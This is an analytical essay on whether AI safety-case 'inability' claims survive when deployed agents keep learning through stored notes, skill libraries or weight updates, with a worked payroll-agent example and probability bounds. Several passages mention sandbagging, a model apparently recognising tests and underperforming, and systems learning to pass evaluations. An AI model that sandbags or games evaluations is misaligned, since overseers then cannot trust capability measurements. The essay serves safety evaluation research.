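# What an AI inability claim should cover when the agent keeps learning after release

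## Inability claims and what changes in an AI agent after release

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The practice developed in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where companies had traditionally shown that a plant was safe by following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow the rules without thinking through everything that might go wrong. With a safety case, the system instead counts as unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

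Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, apply the idea to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They divide a safety case into objectives (how safe is safe enough), arguments, evidence, and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). They also report the long-standing criticism that the method gives false comfort because an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review, and they concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works.

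One worked sketch of a safety case sets the objective as a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with a thousand deaths or more. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) also builds time into the definition. It requires a safety case to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a deployment window stays under some threshold, for example 0.1%. The deployment window is the period during which the system operates in its setting, and extending it requires a reassessment. So the conclusion covers months or years, while the tests behind it happen on particular days, usually before release, on one fixed set of weights (the numbers inside a model that training sets). This mismatch starts to matter when the agent keeps learning.

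There is more than one way to argue that an AI system will do no harm. Clymer and colleagues sort the options with a robber and a diamond. If the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, the diamond is safe whether or not anyone guards it: that is inability. If the robber is a capable adult in jail, the diamond is safe because of the jail, which is control. And if the robber could take it tomorrow but reliably does not steal, that is trustworthiness. (They add deference, which means taking the word of a credible AI adviser, and judged in 2024 that existing systems fell far short of that role.)

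Inability and control are easy to confuse in Anthropic's current models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that have applied for access and passed a check. If Fable fails to help with a dangerous request because a filter stopped the answer, that is control rather than inability. An inability claim about Fable would also have to be true of Mythos, and of the same model with every filter off. Such a claim demands more of the model, but it doesn't require anyone to trust the filters, the staff or the customers.

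### The standard inability argument

Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six claims, and it needs all of them:

1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has worked out the strategies by which users, or the AI system itself, could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe test tasks chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
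3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after testers have fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further, to pass them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing the proxy tasks as it learns, or as people modify it, during the deployment window.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real users and with the system itself.

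Testers use proxy tasks because they can't responsibly find out whether a model can build a bioweapon by letting it try. Examples from 2024 include scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development and opening an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. These examples now look dated, but the logic behind them has held up better. One success proves that a system has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or the model may have held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

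This is why elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, is important. A model that still fails after people have trained it on worked demonstrations probably cannot do the task, but Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this inference rests on assumptions researchers do not yet understand well. The model might have its own route to the goal that the demonstrations do not contain. The demonstrations may be too few or too similar, the training run may go wrong, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training.

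The claim about the red team's competence is also open to doubt, because much of what a model can do depends on the agent program, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions (Clymer and colleagues call this scaffolding). Testers are unlikely to find the best agent program for every task, so they have to argue either that later improvements will be too small to matter or that someone will be watching for them.

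### Staying incapable during the deployment window

Four of the six claims concern work that testers finish before release. The claim about the red team is partly about the future, since better agent programs may appear later. The claim that the system will stay incapable is entirely about the future, and no test on release day can establish it directly.

Clymer and colleagues describe two ways the claim could turn out to be false. A model that cannot help develop a biological weapon might infer the missing steps after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Or a developer might publish the weights, and someone might then train the model to help develop such a weapon. Both examples involve a change in the weights, but the claim's wording ("as they learn or are modified") is broad enough to also cover an agent whose weights stay fixed while its notes grow.

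The first of their two remedies is to keep measuring the system's abilities after release. This works only if the weights are secure, because nobody can recall a model once strangers hold copies of it. Secure weights are also a prerequisite for the *control* arguments in the same paper, and the power to withdraw a system is a restriction that the developer imposes on it. A developer who answers "what if it learns?" with "we would notice and switch it off" has therefore switched from an inability argument to a control argument. It may be a good argument, but it needs its own evidence of how often the measurements run, on which copies of the system, and how fast anyone can act on a bad result.

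The second remedy is forecasting with a margin of safety. The developer estimates how far the system's ability could rise, for instance by extrapolating the relation between training compute and capability, and then shows that the estimated level is still well below the dangerous one. To measure the margin, testers need tasks graded by difficulty, such as components of the dangerous task or easier versions of it. If a model can complete only an easy exercise, and the dangerous task is a real-world cyberattack without help, the margin is the difference in difficulty between the two.

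This keeps the argument about inability, but training compute is a poor guide to the abilities of an agent that writes things down, because the compute that went into its weights stays the same while its notes and tools accumulate. A forecast for such an agent would need to track something else, perhaps weeks of use. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues comes closer to covering this kind of agent. It includes buffers for one year of expected gains from better agent programs and prompts and for further training worth over 10% of the pre-training compute, and it requires a new safety case once those buffers run out. It does not separately account for what the agent itself has stored.

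### Where inability claims still carry weight in late 2026

Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but expected them to weaken as systems became more capable, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. In cybersecurity, the argument already no longer works for the strongest models.

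On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The level comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous abilities. Critical means that the model, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer that gives a model this rating cannot also make an inability claim about cyberattacks, so it has to argue from control or trustworthiness instead.

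CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that a specialist security model had also been rated Critical, one level above its predecessor's rating of High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates both new models Critical, according to passages quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol, the lighter of the two, as the choice for everyday work, so the rating reached the everyday model eleven weeks after a flagship model first received it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

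An outside test by the UK's AI Security Institute points the same way. The institute spent five months building a simulated corporate network and asked models to obtain the system administrator's encrypted password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168, according to УНІАН's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report that relays The Guardian. The institute turned the model's cyber safeguards off, which is the right condition for judging inability. The network was smaller and simpler than a real one and had no security team watching it, so the result does not show that the model could go unnoticed in a real company. Still, GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded every time, while OpenAI's earlier models never had.

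The security firm Irregular set GPT-6.2 Astra a range of challenges. Infobae reports that the 15 hardest remained unsolved and that no model broke into a fully protected target. An inability claim about those 15 challenges would be true, but it would be of little help in deciding whether to release the model.

The claim has lasted longer in biology and chemistry, but only for the higher of the two thresholds described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and Anthropic accepts that its model has them. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can substitute for rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing *novel* weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Three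 weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about that model, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2 and again places it below CB-2. The evidence thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* is less reassuring than that conclusion. Of 16 participants in an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions unaided, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how new its ideas were. thezvi accepts Anthropic's conclusion but asks what higher number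 would have changed it. This question is serious for a claim that has to last, because nobody can calculate a margin of safety without a stated point at which ability becomes dangerous.

OpenAI is in a similar position. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology and chemistry, below Critical, and thezvi quotes it as beginning to prepare for a model that reaches Critical. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment that included a variant without biological safeguards, found mixed changes rather than a distinct jump. Another outside tester found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did less than its best. This is unconfirmed, though OpenAI does report more signs of evaluation awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra. If thezvi is right, the claim about reliable elicitation fails, regardless of the claim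 about the deployment window.

Automated AI research is more contested. Anthropic wrote in September that Opus 5.5 was far from substituting for its research staff and that it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. thezvi rejects the corresponding judgement for Mythos 5.2, citing an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate refers to a different internal model of roughly similar strength. OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra, but not Sol, as High for self-improvement.

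For the strongest models, the clearest remaining inability claim is about novel biological and chemical weapons. That claim is made with some doubt, and scores on the measures behind it have been rising lately, so it probably leaves little margin for what a system learns after release. Inability claims are better supported for models some way behind the frontier, and plenty of ordinary software work does not need a frontier model.

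### Three places where a released system can learn

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) distinguishes three levels of learning after release by where the system stores the change.

At the lowest level, the agent learns within a session. Information builds up from turn to turn and disappears when the session ends. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which have been able to run on GPT-6.2 since November, work this way. A session can be long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, describes a coding model trained to continue past the limit of its context window (the text a model can take in at once) through a process called compaction. This lets it work over millions of tokens, or word fragments, in a single task.

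At the next level, the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions, while the weights stay fixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues give as examples memory across sessions, document retrieval, and Anthropic's agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. Everything an agent keeps outside its weights in this way is its stored state. In their survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how retrieval systems that could only look things up have become memories that the agent also writes to, and how fixed sets of tools have become libraries of skills that the agent generates, reuses and combines.

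At the third level, experience changes the model's weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this as still under research and give examples of experimental methods, such as test-time training, which adjusts a model while it is working. Customers more often get changed weights when the developer replaces the model with a new version. Anthropic, for example, announced Fable 5.2 ten weeks after it published the system card for Fable 5.1. Developers test a new version and publish a new system card for it, but they don't write one when an agent saves a new script.

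Hou and colleagues distinguish learning from extra effort by whether the change persists. A model that searches longer or samples many answers may do better on one question, but the system is usually unchanged afterwards. Testers can account for extra effort by allowing the model the same effort in the test, but they cannot give it notes that do not exist yet.

Learning need not make a system more dangerous. Pacchiardi and colleagues list ways ability can fall, for example when an agent specialises in one field at the expense of others or gets worse after very many sessions. They also list transfer, where progress in one skill improves another that seems unrelated. Transfer makes an inability claim harder to maintain, because a developer who watches only for practice at the dangerous task would miss it. Retesting everything after every change would catch it, but Pacchiardi and colleagues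 consider that infeasible.

### A coding agent with six months to run

In this invented example, a company of about 300 people sells payroll software. In January it gives its engineers a coding agent for six months, the deployment window. The model is cheap and well behind the frontier, and the company has fixed the version, so the weights will not change. The agent reads a notes file at the start of each session and adds to it at the end. It also has a skill library, a folder where it saves scripts and procedures that worked so it can reuse them.

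The developer's safety case makes the inability claim that the agent cannot break into a corporate network from start to finish without a skilled person's help. In December, the testers fine-tuned the model and tried several agent programs, and it failed the proxy tasks. The notes file and skill library were empty in every test.

By the end of March, the notes file has 200 entries and the library holds 60 scripts. One script lists every service on the company's network that runs outdated software, and another diagnoses failed logins. The engineers asked for both for legitimate reasons, but in December the agent would have had to do each job from scratch and would sometimes have got it wrong.

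To check in March whether the inability claim is still true, one first has to decide whether it covered only the weights, the weights and what the agent has stored, or the whole system over the six months. The weights have not changed since the December tests. The 60 scripts may add nothing to the agent's ability to attack a network, but the tests cannot show whether they do, because none of the scripts existed then.

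## Three answers to what an inability claim is about

To make the payroll company's problem easier to state, let M be the weights, s the stored state and H the agent program. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) divides the system similarly, defining continual learning in language-model agents as updates to the model's parameters, to the state that persists in its harness (another word for the agent program), or to both. The system's ability, C(M, s, H), is the highest success rate anyone could get from that combination on the dangerous task with every safeguard off. The danger threshold, d, is the success rate at which the developer would have to drop the inability claim. A subscript 0 marks the system as it was on the day of the test.

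An inability claim can then mean any of three things:

- The *snapshot claim* is that the weights fall short of the threshold as tested: C(M₀, s₀, H₀) < d. Usually s₀ is empty.
- The *state claim* is that the same weights fall short with any stored state from a set S that the developer has described: C(M₀, s, H₀) < d for every s in S. The set might contain one particular notes file, or every file below a certain size that the engineers' work could plausibly produce.
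- The *period claim* is that the whole system, changes included, is unlikely to reach the threshold at any point in a window of length T: Pr[C(Mₜ, sₜ, Hₜ) ≥ d at some time t between 0 and T] ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerated probability.

Only the period claim contains a probability, because nobody knows in January what the engineers will ask for or what the agent will write down. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. A developer who relies on inability alone has to keep ε at or below that limit, or argue that a system that crosses the threshold will rarely cause a catastrophe.

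The period claim implies the snapshot claim. The system's state on day 0 is known, so if its ability were already at d, the probability in the formula would be 1, which exceeds any tolerance below 1. The state claim also implies the snapshot claim, as long as s₀ belongs to S. The snapshot claim implies neither of the other two. The period claim doesn't imply the state claim, because S may contain a dangerous notes file that is very unlikely ever to exist. The state claim doesn't imply the period claim if the system can end up outside S, or if M or H changes.

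Some invented figures show how the snapshot claim can be true and the period claim false after the same test. Suppose that breaking into the company's network takes ten steps, that the agent gets each step right half the time even with the testers' best efforts, and that one failed step ends the attempt. The agent then succeeds in 0.5¹⁰ of its attempts, or about 0.1%. The developer has set the threshold d at 1%, so the snapshot claim is true in December. By spring the agent has saved scripts for some of the steps, and a saved script works every time. With three scripts the success rate is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. With four it is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, which is over the threshold. If ordinary work was likely to produce those four scripts before the end of June, the period claim was already false when the company switched the agent on in January, even though the December test was accurate and the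 weights never changed.

These figures only illustrate a mechanism, because real steps are not independent, scripts break, and an agent can often try again. Saved solutions make steps that might have failed almost certain to succeed, and a long attack has many such steps. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, a 2025 essay, gives the commercial reason to expect agents to save solutions. Once an agent has worked something out, its owner doesn't want to pay for the same reasoning again or risk the agent failing next time.

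### The case that memory is only a prompt

Chan notes in the ICML talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single static base model. There is a good argument that this assumption is harmless for an agent whose weights stay fixed.

Such a model can only use its notes by reading them. The agent program copies them into the context window, and the model computes its output from the weights and that text, just as it would if a user had typed the same words. Pacchiardi and colleagues write the output as a draw from p(· | z, x), where x is the current input and z is the system's internal state. If the only part of z that changes is text, we can move that text into x and treat a run with notes as a run without notes on a longer prompt. The tested weights can therefore do anything the agent can do with its notes,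 given the right prompt. A tester who had found the best possible prompt would have an upper limit on what the agent could do with any notes file.

The definition of inability supports this too. Clymer and colleagues require the claim to hold even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. A stranger who downloaded the weights could write any notes file, so the claim already covers whatever notes an agent writes for itself. The testers have also fine-tuned the model on the proxy tasks, and it would be surprising if 200 notes about payroll software taught it more about hacking than that fine-tuning did.

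Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a similar objection, that developers already use fine-tuning, red-teaming and elicitation to find out what a system could become. They reply that the aim is analogous, but that current practice ignores specific information about the future deployment. They thereby concede that elicitation could cover notes in principle. The remaining dispute is whether testers' elicitation covers them in practice.

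### What the argument leaves out

Each prompt a tester tries gives a lower limit on what the model can do, but an inability claim needs an upper limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 100,000 possible notes files of 20,000 tokens, though nearly all of them are gibberish and testers don't search blindly. The number of possible files therefore matters less than how what experts write in a few weeks of testing compares with what an agent accumulates in months of trial and error on real systems.

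*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is part of a 2026 sequence on the forum LessWrong by researchers at Aether, an AI safety group. It uses a point from Alex Mallen to explain why testers would struggle to catch up with a deployed agent. Testers can fabricate a memory as large as the agent's, but it is much harder to fabricate the causal chains inside it, where something the agent learned in week three led it to try something in week nine. Although Mallen is concerned with bad values spreading between copies of a model, the difficulty is the same for skills.

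Fine-tuning doesn't fully close this gap, because demonstrations cover only some routes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, might find others. But Clymer and colleagues treat a failure after reinforcement learning as weaker evidence of inability, because this training doesn't directly encourage intelligent exploration. An agent that works for six months does a lot of exploring at the customer's expense.

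Stored state also contains things that testers could not have elicited because they didn't exist at the time of testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish capabilities from factual knowledge, such as a memorised access key or a customer's billing record, and from affordances, meaning the tools, permissions and connections that let a system act. This separation is awkward for an inability claim, which is about an outcome, though it makes sense for describing a system's general talents. If the agent noted down an administrator's password in February, it can now get into the network without having become any cleverer. Testers can partly compensate by planting a mock password in a simulated network, at least for the kinds of facts they can foresee.

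Some inability claims rest on the model's ignorance. A developer may filter papers about a dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a deployed agent may come across the same material at work. A model can absorb only a limited amount in a single session, but an agent that keeps learning could take the material in piece by piece.

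The appeal to the best possible prompt has a deeper problem. Suppose S contains every possible text. One of those texts is a finished attack program that an expert wrote for this network, with a line at the top telling the agent to run it. Any agent that can run a script then counts as able to break in, however weak its model is. So if the snapshot claim means "whatever the prompt", it is false of nearly every agent with a command line. Testers avoid this by leaving out prompts that do the work for the model, but then they need a rule for which prompts to leave out. The sensible rule is to count only the texts that the agent could come to hold through its own work, or with help from people who lack the skill themselves. Which texts those are depends on how long the agent runs and what people ask it to do, so the argument does not make the deployment period irrelevant, as it was meant to.

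The premise that everything passes through the prompt also has limits. It is true of each call to the model, but the store can be far larger than the context window, so a long project may draw on more text than any single prompt could hold. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the opening post of the Aether sequence, lists memory banks that hold a model's internal activations instead of words, and these may put a model into states that no typed prompt would produce. It also lists the agent program and the tools among the parts that can change during use. The argument does not cover weight updates, because the tester's best prompt was for a different set of weights.

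### When a snapshot is enough

A snapshot test can still support a period claim if a few conditions hold. Let Ĉ be the best result the testers obtained, and let μ be the most by which any stored state in S could lift the system above that result. Suppose that:

1. the weights and the agent program stay as they were in the test;
2. Ĉ + μ is below d;
3. the chance that the stored state leaves S during the window is at most ε.

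While the stored state is inside S, the system's ability cannot exceed Ĉ + μ, which is below the threshold. The system can reach the threshold only by leaving S, and the chance that it leaves is at most ε. The period claim is therefore that the chance of reaching the threshold is at most ε. If the developer expects to change the agent program during the window, the testers can include the expected variants, and μ must then cover them too.

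The snapshot argument usually assumes that μ is zero. For a weak enough model, the value of μ hardly matters. Clymer and colleagues mention GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it is hard to imagine a notes file that would change that. Closer to the threshold, the scale used to measure the margin can mislead. In the ten-step example, the gap between 0.1% and 1% amounts to only 3.3 steps, or four good scripts, even though a factor of ten sounds comfortable.

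Developers can also make S small. If the agent program wipes the store after every task, S contains only what a single session can build up, and testers have a realistic chance of covering that. (Whether a developer who relies on wiping is still making an inability argument, or is now making a control argument, is a separate question.) A shorter window also helps, because the agent can reach fewer stored states.

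### Documents that someone can delete

Writers on this question disagree mainly about when learning after release starts to undermine an inability claim. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 blog post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez places that point at changes to the model's weights. He imagines CodeBot, a coding assistant whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and after six months CodeBot knows more about exploiting vulnerabilities than it did when evaluators judged its ability limited. The evaluators tested the original model, M, but users interact with its updated versions, M′, M″ and so on. Barez describes such an evaluation as having a half-life.

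He explicitly leaves memory and document retrieval out of this. A chatbot that recalls a user's name is looking it up, and its weights haven't changed. If a retrieved document is harmful, someone can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. On this view, a snapshot claim about an agent that only keeps notes remains valid until the developer next changes the model.

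People can undo learning stored in text more easily than learning stored in weights, but this doesn't affect whether the agent has an ability. Until someone notices the dangerous document and deletes it, the agent has whatever ability the document gives it. A developer who relies on deletion is making a control argument. If CodeBot's weights stayed fixed and it saved the security researchers' techniques in a skill library instead, the evaluators' report would be just as out of date after six months. Changes to weights are also more reversible than the comparison suggests. A developer who has kept a copy of the old weights can restore them, though the model then loses everything it has learned since, whereas people can remove one item of text and keep the rest.

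Barez is also a co-author of the paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues, which came out later in the year and cites his post as an accessible account of the problem. The paper includes a much wider range of learning among the kinds that undermine a test at release, counting stored notes and even what builds up within a session. The post and the paper describe narrower and wider versions of the same concern, and only the wider one covers the agents companies already use.

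### Following the path of behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose *trajectory-centred evaluation*, which means evaluating how a system's behaviour changes as it learns. They describe a system at any moment by its behavioural profile, which combines its capabilities (what it can do) with its propensities (what it tends to do). An inability claim concerns only capabilities. They aim to map the profiles a system can reach and how likely it is to reach each one under various conditions, and to forecast how a particular deployed copy's profile will change.

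To make the map, testers would build a sandbox in which the system works through many long histories in parallel. They could write the inputs themselves, which allows systematic and hostile testing, or simulate users and surroundings that react to what the system does. They could also let the system choose what to do next, although it might then recognise the test and behave differently. At regular intervals, the testers would pause the system's learning, measure its capabilities and propensities, and let the learning resume.

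The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post raises the concern that, under repeated testing, a system that learns from everything also learns from its evaluations and may get better at passing them instead of getting safer. Suspending the learning addresses this. For an agent with notes, testers can simply copy the notes file and skill library, run the proxy tasks on the copy, and delete it afterwards.

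The forecasts would come from a predictive monitor, a model trained on the sandbox histories. Each training example combines a system's state at one point, the interactions that followed and the profile that testers measured afterwards. The monitor takes a deployed copy's current state and likely next inputs and estimates, for instance, the chance that some ability will pass a threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the map to matter more for drift through ordinary use, and the forecasts more against someone deliberately steering a system.

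For the payroll agent, this might mean simulating six months of engineering work 50 times, pausing at the end of each simulated month to run the ten-step attack on a copy of the agent. Each pause tests a state claim about one stored state. The share of the 50 histories that cross the threshold at one or more pauses estimates the probability in the period claim. This estimate would miss crossings between pauses, and 50 histories are far too few to establish a probability as low as 0.1%. The simulated engineers would also have to resemble the real ones.

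Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a research programme and acknowledge that it could fail in two ways. Small early differences could grow until forecasting is hopeless, or a system could have settled patterns of behaviour that never appear in the sandbox. They regard both as empirical questions that early experiments on today's agents would help answer. They respond to the objection that output filters are enough by arguing that a system may develop abilities that a filter misses or detects too late. They think retesting after every learning step suited older systems that learned a series of well-defined tasks, but a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user has too many tasks and too many copies to retest.

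### The middle position on text memory

The Aether sequence falls between these two works. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* sorts learning agents by whether their updates are bounded (the agent cannot drift arbitrarily far from the version testers examined), whether people can read the updates, and whether copies share them. The worst combination is learning that is unbounded, unreadable and shared. It is "cautiously optimistic" that audits which don't simulate deployment will suffice for memory that is text-based and sufficiently bounded.

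*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth post, responds directly to Pacchiardi and colleagues and recommends their sandboxes and monitors as research directions. It leaves open whether there is a way around the two obstacles to prediction, and says it hasn't considered the question enough. It also recommends steering the field towards memories in plain language that people can edit and roll back.

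Their optimism is easier to accept for values than for abilities, and most of the sequence is about values. Plain text helps a lot with finding out what an agent has learned, but much less with finding out what it can now do. If an agent writes down that it should conceal its actions, a reviewer or a monitoring model can see that this is bad. A script that lists outdated services on a network looks like routine maintenance. People can't tell from reading the file how much it would contribute to an attack, because that depends on what else is in the library and what the model can already do.

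It is also unclear how long developers will limit agents to learning through text. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* warns that agents restricted to text might lose out to more capable competitors, and it presents a strong case that some kinds of learning need changes to the weights. If this is right, a growing share of agents will not meet the condition that M stays fixed.

### One agent or a fleet

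The notation so far describes one agent with one store, but the developer of the payroll company's agent might have a thousand such customers. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that learning through storage or weights can happen separately for each user or centrally for everyone, and the period claim means something different in each case.

If every customer's agent has its own store, each copy develops differently. Suppose each copy independently has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold within six months. The chance that at least one of the thousand crosses is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that figure at 0.1% for the whole fleet, each copy would need a chance of about one in a million. The copies also won't be equally risky, because one that works for a security consultancy will collect very different scripts from one that works on payroll.

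If the copies share a store, there is only one stored state to worry about, but it grows much faster. A thousand agents that each work for six months gather 500 years of experience between them, so a window stated in calendar time no longer reflects how much the system has learned. When the shared state crosses the threshold, all thousand copies cross together. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes several coding agents working from one shared instruction file as an early example of this. The paper raises the concern that values could spread through such a file, and a useful attack script would spread in the same way. The paper favours text memory overall but accepts that it is easier to copy than weights.

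A fleet may also be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by making the safety case about the *macrosystem*, the whole collection of models, other software and people that a developer deploys, which may include millions of copies of a model. The developer first shows that each part is unlikely to cause the unacceptable outcome alone, and then that the parts are unlikely to cause it by interacting. The outcomes in these safety cases are so bad that it matters little which copy causes them, so the tolerated probability has to apply to the whole fleet. The stored state in a test should likewise be the largest that any copy can read. If the agents draw on every customer's notes, for example, the test should include all of those notes, not just one customer's.

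### When the tested system is no longer the same system

Barez asks whether a model becomes a new version after learning from a million interactions, or from ten million, and finds no natural boundary. The same question arises for an agent with 200 notes. If the developer's case depends on the agent still being the system the testers examined, someone has to decide when it no longer is.

One possible rule is that a system stays the same as long as its weights do. Anyone with access to the weight files can check this in seconds by comparing them. But under this rule, the January agent and the June agent count as the same system, which is the assumption in dispute.

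Barez suggests another rule, *drift bounds*, which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state and would trigger a new evaluation if it went too far. Developers would need to measure from the evaluated state because, if they compared each day's system only with the previous day's, they could approve a hundred tiny changes in a row and end up with a system they would never have approved in one step. They would also have to choose what to measure, since a change's size may not reflect its effect. Adding one password to a notes file may matter more than adding a hundred pages on code formatting. For weights, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* discusses limiting how much an updated model's output may differ from the original's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs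 from another. If developers compute it only on everyday work, it doesn't measure how much the model's output on the dangerous task has changed.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose describing AI systems by their behavioural profiles, much as psychology describes people by fairly stable traits instead of by their genes and complete life histories. They avoid comparing internal states because those states have too many dimensions and mean different things in different systems. By their standard, a system with new weights may count as the same system in a safety case, while one with old weights and a new script may not. This seems the right standard for an inability claim, since the claim is about what the system can do. The developer has to show that the December evidence still sets an upper bound on what the June agent can do, without having to settle whether it is "really" the December agent.

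A developer who describes S also has to say whether it includes code the agent has changed. The notes file and the skill library clearly belong to the agent's stored state. But the payroll agent has also spent months editing the company's code, and if it makes a confusing module clearer, it will understand that module more easily next time. Deleting the notes would not undo this, so a tester who resets only the notes file has not restored the December system.

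Comparing the weights would reassure the payroll company on any day of the six months, because the weights never change. Comparing the stored files would show a library that gets a little longer each week, and the agent's fourth useful script would look like any other addition. The company would learn that the agent had crossed the threshold only if someone attached the whole library to a copy of the agent and ran the ten-step attack again.

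## What probability theory says about claims that cover a period

The payroll agent's developer set the danger threshold, d, at a 1% chance of success per attack. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many times people will attack the agent in six months. If N independent attacks each succeed with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

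If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 attempts and 99.996% over 1,000. The period claim could therefore be true, with the agent just below the threshold d for the whole window, and someone would still very probably break in. The developer has to choose d based on the number of attempts. To keep the total chance at 1% over 1,000 attempts, p has to stay at about one in 100,000.

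Real attempts are rarely independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the chance of at least one success. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a method that always works, and otherwise it always fails. The chance of at least one success is then 1% whether it makes one attempt or 1,000, because the attempts all succeed or fail together. But an agent that writes down why an attack failed has a better chance next time.

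### What a run of failures establishes

Testers don't know p, the chance of success on each trial, so they run n trials and count the successes. For an inability claim, they hope to count none. If they do, the usual upper bound on p is the largest value at which n failures in a row would still happen at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is above about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

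In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained this "rule of three" to fellow surgeons, who were publishing series of keyhole operations in which no patient lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The upper limit on the risk of such an outcome ranged from 0.4% to 12% per operation, depending on the series.

The same rule bounds p at about 1% after 300 failed attacks, which is still compatible with a near-certain chance of at least one success over 1,000 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the total chance over 1,000 attempts is at most 1%, testers would need about 298,000 trials without a success. In general, they need about 3/r trials for every attempt they expect during deployment, where r is the total chance they will accept. At r = 0.1%, that is 3,000 trials per expected attempt. The UK AI Security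 Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated network cost about $168 per attempt. At that price, 298,000 attempts would cost about $50 million.

An upper bound isn't a prediction, though. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests. The alternative is to average over all the values p might have. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) does this by starting from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any test. After 300 failures, the average value of p is 1/302, or 0.33%, and the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts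 is 77% instead of 99.996%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 99,000 trials, which is a third of the earlier figure but still far too many for an expensive test.

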